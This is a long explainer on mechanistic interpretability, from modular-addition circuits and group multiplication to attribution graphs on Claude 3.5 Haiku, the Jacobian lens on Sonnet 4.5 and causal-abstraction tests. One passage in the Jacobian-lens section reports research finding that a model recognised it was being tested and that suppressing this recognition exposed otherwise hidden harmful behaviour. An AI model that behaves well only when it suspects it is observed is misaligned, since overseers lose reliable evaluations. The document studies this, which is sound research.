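Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. At frequency 1, the number 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The first two identities combine these points into (0.62, 0.78), the position of 1 on the circle. The table gives the scores of all seven answers at each frequency.

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
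| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone ranks the right answer first, with a score of 1, but the answers on either side of it score 0.62. Each frequency gives its next-highest scores to different wrong answers. When the network adds the waves, they all peak at the right answer and cancel elsewhere.

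With p = 113, the best wrong answer scores much closer to the right one. Any single frequency gives the right answer 1 and the best wrong answer 0.9985, so the network would need a wave about 6,500 high to put the right answer 10 logits ahead. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one 2.59, and waves just over 4 high would give the same lead. Weight decay penalises the large weights that a single tall wave would require, which plausibly explains why the network used several frequencies. The choice of frequencies seems to depend on the random start. Four more networks trained in the same way each used three or four frequencies, and no two sets were the same.

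### What each line of evidence rules out

Nanda and colleagues offered four lines of evidence, and each excludes a different way for the account to be wrong.

| Evidence | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in the embedding | Only 6 of 56 have a significant size, and later layers use 5 of them | A lookup table without structure |
| Route from the MLP neurons to the logits | It has about ten directions, and activations along them match cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), with 93–98% of the variance explained | Waves for a and b that the network never combines |
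| Single neurons | For 433 of 512, products and sums of waves at one frequency explain over 85% of the variance | A pattern that appears only when one adds up many unrelated neurons |
| Ablation | Deleting the ten directions raises the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, while guessing evenly gives 4.73 | Waves that are a by-product of some other procedure |

The team also ran the reverse ablation, keeping only the ten directions. The loss halved, so whatever else the neurons contained was slightly harmful noise. The improvement means little because the loss was already minute. Together, the two ablations show that these directions are both necessary and sufficient for the network's answers, which is more than researchers showed for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2.

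The account is weakest on multiplication. An attention head can multiply because it scales its values by attention weights that also depend on the input. Two of the heads do this, for frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mostly amplify the embedding. The MLP has to compute the products for the remaining three frequencies, and the fitted formulas describe what its neurons output without explaining how ReLUs multiply. Yip and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the neurons approximate an integral, the way one estimates the area under a curve from samples.

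Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to explain the delayed jump. They went back through training and measured the loss on the training sums with those frequencies deleted from the logits. For the first 1,400 passes this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400 it rose, although the ordinary losses on training and test sums hardly moved. During this period the network was coming to rely on the waves. Weight decay removed the memorised part only after that, and the test loss dropped suddenly as it did. The network had therefore learned the general procedure well before its answers showed it. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will come.

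### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They called the procedure described above the "clock". In one set of networks, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally and couldn't multiply anything. These networks still learned to add perfectly, and their embeddings still formed circles, but they didn't use the clock.

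They add the two positions directly and so work with the point halfway between them:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, much like finding the slice of a pizza that a piece of pepperoni lies on. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value: |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The score of an answer becomes

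|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on the difference between the inputs, which makes the two procedures easy to tell apart. With p = 7, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 both give 1. The clock gives the right answer a score of 3 in both cases, while the pizza gives it 3 for 4 + 4 but only about 1.7 for 3 + 5. When two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the score is nearly zero.

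After Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula explained 75%. With one circle, the network was 33% accurate and failed completely at certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91%, because each circle works at some of the differences where the others fail. A network with ordinary attention and three circles was correct at every difference.

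Circular embeddings fit both the clock and the pizza procedures, so the first line in the table above can't show that Nanda and colleagues' account is the right one. The fit to the logits is more useful, because weighted waves in a+b−c explained 95% of the variance in their network, well above what the clock formula achieved on a pizza network.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, from none to all. Trained networks used pizza below a fairly sharp threshold and clock above it, and the threshold was higher in wider networks. Some networks near the threshold may use one procedure on some circles and the other on the rest. But the two procedures together explain only a minority of the networks the team trained. By a strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did about 10% of those with two to four layers. Others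 arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the paper does not explain.

### One account for both?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the difference as one between adding angles and adding vectors. Several papers have since looked for a level of description at which the difference disappears. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the various circuits all implement a single algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits work from 2025 with unifying all the known circuits as an "approximate CRT".

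CRT stands for the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 and remainder 4 on division by 5. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up exactly like this, but the network above does something close. Because 113/14 is about 8, frequency 14 barely separates answers that are 8 apart, which means it gives roughly the remainder on division by 8. Another frequency gives a different rough remainder, and together they single out one answer.

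Such an account is attractive because it explains why the clock and the pizza both need several frequencies. They are still different mechanisms, though. They differ in where the network performs the nonlinear computation and in how its confidence on 3 + 5 compares with its confidence on 4 + 4, so a researcher who wants to predict the effect of an intervention still needs to know which one a network uses.

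The wave method also seems to work for more than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* extends the analysis to modular multiplication, which turns into addition if one writes each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Large language models have their own mechanisms for addition. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for sums, months and weekdays.

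### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements that obeys a few laws. Another is S₅, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. As an earlier section mentioned, two teams reached contradictory explanations of how networks with a single hidden layer combine the elements of such groups.

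Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ changes nothing, meaning c is right. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), and the procedure is the clock. For S₅, one representation has a trace equal to the number of objects left in place minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer wrong by a single swap scores 2.

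In the network they examined, this trace and the trace of one other representation explained 85% of the variance in the logits. When they deleted the remaining 15%, the loss didn't change.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gives a different explanation of the same network on the same task. The inputs to a neuron were nearly constant across large sets of rearrangements known as cosets. A typical set contains the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to its set. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and raise the scores of answers outside the set relative to those inside. On this account, the network narrows down the answer by elimination rather than by multiplying matrices.

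In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described the neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the ReLUs multiply matrices. The coset account allowed many different weights, including some that would make the network fail. It also left out the bias and didn't explain why each neuron uses only one representation.

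Their own account rests on a small set of vectors that the matrices merely shuffle. For the main representation of S₅ there are five, one per object, spaced evenly in four dimensions. A complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of them, which makes 25. The formula that Wu and colleagues give looks forbidding, but for S₅ it simplifies. The circuit in effect gives each object j a number hⱼ. If an answer is wrong by a rearrangement g, its score is

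constant − Σⱼ max(0, h_g(j) − hⱼ)

If the answer is right, g moves nothing and the penalty is zero. If g swaps two objects whose numbers are 1 and 4, the penalty is 3. Any rearrangement that raises the number in one place must lower it in another, so every wrong answer has a penalty above zero as long as the five numbers all differ.

The new account also explains a puzzle in Chughtai and colleagues' data. Two representations of S₅ have matrices of the same size, yet networks learn one of them much more often. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors instead of five, and so 100 neurons instead of 25. More generally, the fewer vectors a representation needs, the more often networks learn it. I think this is good evidence for the account, because the puzzle was known before anyone had thought of the vectors.

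Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the series on a network for which that account cannot hold and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but Stander and colleagues' results were weak evidence for it, so Wu and colleagues turned to proofs. A later section covers the general problem of several explanations fitting the same tests.

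### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, started from the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. Their proof uses a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights. The explanation of how the network works determines what the program can simplify. The program in effect ablates any unexplained part by setting it to its most harmful value. A bad explanation therefore gives a bound that is true but too low to be useful, such as "at least 0%".

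They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no MLP. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The team wrote 102 versions of the proof, which used more or less of this explanation. Here are some of them:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
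|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof is a good trade-off. It is about four million times shorter than trying everything, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further loses much more accuracy. According to the explanation, for instance, attention depends only on the size of a number, which is nearly true. The shorter proofs treat this as exactly true, so they have to allow for the largest effect the error could have. In networks where the claim was closer to the truth, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees. A measure of how good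 an explanation is should behave this way, since it reflects both brevity and faithfulness.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, a single run is enough to find the margin by which the ideal network's logit for the right answer exceeds the others. The program then bounds how far the real logits can be from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must give the right answer.

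Trying all the inputs took 2.2 seconds on average, and the proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The proof based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them.

This favours Wu and colleagues, but not conclusively. They wrote the coset proof themselves, and turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that a defender of cosets might have made differently. They concede that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* still describes the coset work as having refuted the matrix account's claim to universality, and does not reconcile the two. Wu and colleagues' own account is also incomplete. When they inspected the networks, 45 of the 100 deviated from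 it, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. They looked because the proofs had failed. The properties that the earlier teams had reported were present in all 100 networks, so checking for those would have given no sign of a problem.

The method becomes less effective as networks grow because worst-case errors compound. Gross and colleagues found this even with one layer. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and the product is very close to the simple form in the explanation. But when they simplified each matrix separately, the program had to allow for all the small errors combining in the most damaging way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. If each of 30 steps could increase an error by 10%, for example, the worst-case error would be 17 times as large, even if the deviations mostly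 cancel in practice.

To avoid this, the proof would need a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand, because the leftover errors have no structure to describe. They suggest estimating what the errors typically do instead of assuming the worst. This might scale better, but it would no longer guarantee anything.

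## Tracing a large language model's answer

An explanation of how a network does modular addition can cover every input the network will ever receive. With large language models, researchers often try only to explain why a model gave one answer to one prompt. Anthropic published a method for this in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build an "attribution graph", a diagram of the features active on a prompt, with arrows for their effects on each other and on the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

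### Replacing the neurons

The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, which covers one layer, it has features that each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l · x_l)

ŷ_l = W_dec,1→l · a_1 + W_dec,2→l · a_2 + … + W_dec,l→l · a_l

Here x_l is the stream at layer l, a_l lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and ŷ_l should match the output of the real MLP. Training minimises the squared error over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

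Letting features write to later layers makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version used only features in layer 1. But the ordinary transcoders also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original model works that way too, the shorter graph misdescribes its mechanism.

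Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement on an 18-layer research model. When they replaced all its MLPs with a dictionary of 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. They excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Haiku's dictionary had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model, so the best-known case studies rely on the less accurate replacement.

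### Building the graph

A replacement that changes the answer half the time can't explain the answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention weights, its rescaling factors, and the difference between each MLP's real output and the reconstruction. They then add these differences back as error terms and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the features are good, because the error terms would make up for whatever the features missed, even if the features were useless.

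Freezing makes the direct effects between features linear. One feature's effect on another is its activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the effects on it. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals, −0.3 from a feature for another city and 0.6 from an error term. The total is 3.5, and the researcher knows the source of all but the 0.6.

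Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. To decide which to keep, the researchers take their absolute values, scale the connections into each node so that they sum to one, multiply the values along every path to the output, and add up the results. If Dallas supplies 60% of the input to Texas, Texas 50% of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" 80% of the input to the answer, that path counts for 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. Discarding the weakest nodes typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

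Researchers then label the features and group them by hand. In one prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three features. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed. Grouping by hand leaves room for wishful thinking. To limit this, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention.

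Finally, the researchers test the graph by intervening on the original model. Because a feature writes to many layers, they change its contribution over a range of layers, then run the remaining layers. Within the range, the change has only the direct effects shown in the graph, so the results there match the graph automatically. The test is therefore whether later features and, above all, the output change as the graph predicts.

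The interventions are also strong. The researchers usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its original value, which goes further than removing it. Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output. Both choices make it easier to detect that a group matters, but harder to tell how much it matters when the model runs normally.

### From Dallas to Austin

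Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains two paths to this answer. One is a memorised association between the two cities. The other has two steps, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group in turn. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals. The two parts of the question therefore have largely separate effects inside the model.

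In the most convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the middle step. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features for California. Then they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger activations.

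This is good evidence that the model has a two-step mechanism whose middle step can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much the two steps and the shortcut each contribute to the ordinary answer, because the researchers pushed the features beyond their usual values.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write most of a line without regard to the rhyme and select a suitable word only at the end. The researchers expected to find that Haiku did this.

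The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" were active there, and they activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers checked this account in several ways:

- They suppressed both endings and injected a feature for "green", one position at a time. Only the injection at the line break changed the last word.
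- They traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The rabbit features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the rabbit features led the model to choose a transition that suited "habit".
- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems and had the model write the whole line. It ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

Some of the resulting lines are good, such as one that ends with a meadow's "verdant green". But after a first line ending in "Claude", the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme and barely makes sense. Even the bad lines support the claim that these features determine a line's last word, since the model still wrote a grammatical line leading to a word that didn't fit.

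However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The dictionary may lack features for some words, or the model may often improvise. The planning also spans fewer than ten words, far less than planning a task would involve.

### What the graphs leave out

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had no fixed standard for what counted as satisfying, and they acknowledge that the published cases are a biased sample of the successes. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

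Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs in bulk. They compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable for long chains of steps.

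Frozen attention leaves the largest gap. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model continues with "Sally" because induction heads, the mechanism behind the "ABABA" example, find the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Similarly, when Haiku picks 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter next to 1945 but doesn't show how the model recognised the right year. Even in a published success, where Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in several languages, the step from "antonym" to "large" seems to run through attention, so the graph can't show it.

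Error terms can hide the mechanism a researcher is looking for. The researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. A safety researcher would most want explanations for unusual inputs like this, but a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

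The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the answer. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress the features for being unable to answer. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing why its "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found these features by comparing Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin", but a researcher has to suspect such a mechanism before choosing that comparison.

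The groups can also make the mechanism look more general than it is. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a box labelled "say 'during'" can stand for different features on different prompts.

### Words the model is disposed to say

Anthropic's next major study mostly gave up tracing connections between features and looked at which concepts a model has available. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate activation as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates what those layers do on average:

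J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer l and position t affects the final layer at the same or a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the score of "rabbit" by 4 in one context out of ten and has no effect in the others. The average effect is 0.4, so "rabbit" can appear in the list when the model isn't about to say it. Averaging can also hide an effect, because a direction that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half would have an average effect of zero.

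The "J-space" is the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can rebuild. Rebuilding it typically takes at most 25 directions, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

Most of the researchers' experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five outputs 88% of the time. The researchers then split a fuller representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. With both changes scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part succeeded on 59% of trials and swapping the rest succeeded on 5%.

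This result is partly built into the method, as the paper notes, because the lens picks directions for their effect on output words. The results are more surprising in tasks where the model doesn't write the concept. In one, Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens gave "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling the model to focus on it, but more often than giving no instruction about it.

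The model can use a property without representing its name in the J-space, and a list of words from the lens would leave that part of the mechanism out. The researchers showed this in another experiment by asking the model to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. The model chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked which part of speech would come next. The lens also works only for concepts that fit in a single token, apart from some extensions, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Even "nine" followed by "seven" is only a list of intermediate results, and researchers would still have to find the parts of the model that did the subtraction.

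The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes through a shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues claim only a functional resemblance. *J-Space*, an explainer that tries the lens on an open model, says the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The same caution applies to emotions, which Anthropic has also studied in Sonnet 4.5. The workspace paper cites earlier work that found representations of psychological states such as desperation. In safety tests, the lens surfaced words like "panic" and "leverage" even when they were not explicit in the model's output. These words are evidence that the concepts were active, but researchers have to intervene to show that the concepts affected what the model did. The team did this with "fake" and "fictional", which appeared when the model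 seemed to recognise a test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that was otherwise hidden.

### Sentences and automated readers

Barez and colleagues survey two other methods, which produce whole sentences instead of lists of words. Patchscopes copies an activation into a second prompt designed to make the same language model describe it. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to describe activations.

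A sentence can express relations that a list can't, such as that Dallas is in Texas. But the model that writes the sentence has also learned geography, so it may add "Texas" when the activation it receives contains only "Dallas", much as a flexible probe can work out a carry that the original network never computed. One could test for this by swapping the Texas features for California ones, as in the Dallas experiment, and checking whether the description changes to match. Simply asking a model how it reached its answer is even less reliable. When Haiku described how it had added 36 and 59, it gave the method taught in school, which did not match its attribution graph.

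Software now automates much of graph construction. The public library *circuit-tracer* computes an attribution graph for any model that has trained transcoders, displays it in a browser, and lets users change features and see how the output changes. Interpreting the graph is harder to automate. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

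Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a separate research direction and propose guardrails for it. The Dallas graph would be a poor test of an agent that reads graphs because, as with the indirect-object circuit, the agent may remember the published answer. Asking an agent to predict the results of unpublished interventions would be a fairer test.

### A web agent that invents page elements

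All these cases concern a single answer, often a single token. But an agent works through a series of steps, and each action changes what it sees next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual methods to one such agent, the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carrying out tasks on live websites. At each step, the agent had to choose from a list of available actions. In 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% were not on the list. Asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

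The agent seemed to commit to a sensible general strategy without checking whether the page allowed it. With the logit lens, the researchers found words such as "Search" and "Find" in the last few layers, and the Chinese word for "search" often appeared first. At the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, a linear probe could already predict the error. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it would score a random hallucinated action above a random valid one 80% of the time.

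Finding the responsible parts was much harder. The researchers amplified each MLP tenfold and added noise to each attention head. This could produce invalid actions, but they were mostly garbled strings, unlike the plausible search boxes the agent invents by itself, so the interventions didn't reproduce the failure they were meant to explain.

The researchers had more success with the input. Corrupting the list of actions lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while corrupting the task description left it at 0.67. So the list matters, but they couldn't tell which of its properties mislead the agent. Restoring the residual stream recovered at most 0.36 of the lost probability, and that was in the last layer, where it is close to restoring the output itself. No single attention or MLP restoration recovered more than 0.08. The importance of the list also varied, because in about half of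 the valid steps the agent had used the same element before and could copy it from its own history.

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, like the sentences about Mary and John. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen, but the agent then hallucinated only 38% of the time. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in just 28% of cases, and the two runs were often on quite different pages, so there was no longer a matching activation to patch.

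The researchers also tried to repair the failure. The table gives the share of hallucinated actions that became valid and the share of valid actions that became hallucinated.

| Intervention | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the ten heads and three MLPs picked out by the causal tests | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Amplify all heads in layer 22 and halve the MLPs in layers 22–24, the best of many combinations | 8.9% | 2.4% |
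| Push activations along a probe's direction in layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same direction, with the actions in a numbered list instead of JSON | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The probe's direction was by far the most effective. At the rates in the table, it would reduce hallucinations from about 33% of actions to roughly 10%. The sample was small, since the published percentages fit a test on 41 hallucinated actions. An action counted as repaired if it appeared on the list, so it may not help find the Tesla. Doubling the strength of the push repaired none of the hallucinations and broke 97% of the valid actions.

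The drop from 85% to 58% came from changing how the list was written, while the tasks and available actions stayed the same. The direction therefore seems to combine information about hallucination and format. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help separate the two, because the features that best distinguished hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

So the researchers could predict the error, and often correct it, without knowing how the agent arrives at it. The correction has little practical value here, because a simple program that compares each action with the list would catch every hallucination of this kind. It would be more useful for failures that no such check can catch, but it would also be harder to tell whether those had been corrected.

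## Testing whether the proposed mechanism is the real one

Researchers could often correct the web agent's errors without knowing how they arose, so a successful intervention doesn't show that a proposed mechanism is right. A good test is one that a wrong mechanism would probably fail. The most developed test changes one intermediate value in a simple algorithm proposed to describe the network, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree.

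### Swapping one value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first computes a+b and then adds c. The explanation also has to say where the network holds a+b, for example in a certain group of neurons. To test it, a researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 9), then copies the group's activations from the source run into the base run. This is called an interchange intervention. If the explanation is right, the swap replaces 1+2 with 4+5 and leaves c at 3, so the network should output 12. The output would instead be 1+14 = 15 if the neurons held b+c, or 4+2+3 = 9 if they held only a.

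The procedure is activation patching with a more exact prediction. The base input's answer is 6 and the source input's is 18, so a patch that only pushed the network towards the source's answer would not produce 12.

But an output of 12 doesn't settle the matter, because neurons that held only c would also give 1+2+9 = 12. In fact, this source input can't separate several of the possibilities, whereas (2, 4, 7) separates them all:

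| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 12 | 10 |
| a+b | 12 | 9 |
| a+c | 15 | 11 |
| b+c | 15 | 12 |
| a+b+c | 18 | 13 |

In practice, researchers use many pairs of inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) as the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The theory doesn't specify which swaps to try, and the choice affects the score. For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a sum needs a carry, the base and source may have the same value in half of all pairs. In those pairs, swapping changes nothing in the algorithm, so a location that has no effect on the network's output still scores 50%.

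### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, give the general theory behind this test. They treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing them from one another. An alignment gives every variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. It can ignore the remaining neurons. Let τ translate the state of the whole network, and let ω(i) be the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

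τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

This asks for much more than matching outputs, as a small network from the same paper illustrates. It computes the larger of two positive numbers with three ReLUs:

larger(x, y) = ½ [ max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) + max(0, x + y) ]

When the inputs are 5 and 3, the three neurons have values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The network could be described as comparing the two numbers and outputting the larger, which gives the correct output for every input. Suppose the first two neurons' values are copied from the run on (5, 3) into a run on (1, 4). Under the described algorithm, the comparison result would now be that the first number is larger, so the output should be 1. The network instead outputs ½(2 + 0 + 5) = 3.5, because the neurons encode the size of the difference as well as its sign. Geiger and colleagues present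 the comparison as an abstraction of this network, but it seems to fail their own definition of one.

When a variable lies along a direction instead of in particular neurons, researchers change coordinates with an invertible function, usually a rotation, swap one of the new coordinates, and then change back. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. Because the method searches for the location that best fits the explanation, a high score is weaker evidence than it would be for a location chosen in advance.

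### Testing what the explanation leaves out

An interchange intervention tests the variable it swaps, but not the claim that the rest of the network is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests both. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

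If certain neurons hold only a+b, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) are equivalent for those neurons, because a+b is 3 in both. Copying the neurons' values from the second run into the first should leave the answer at 6. If they held a instead, the answer would drop to 5.

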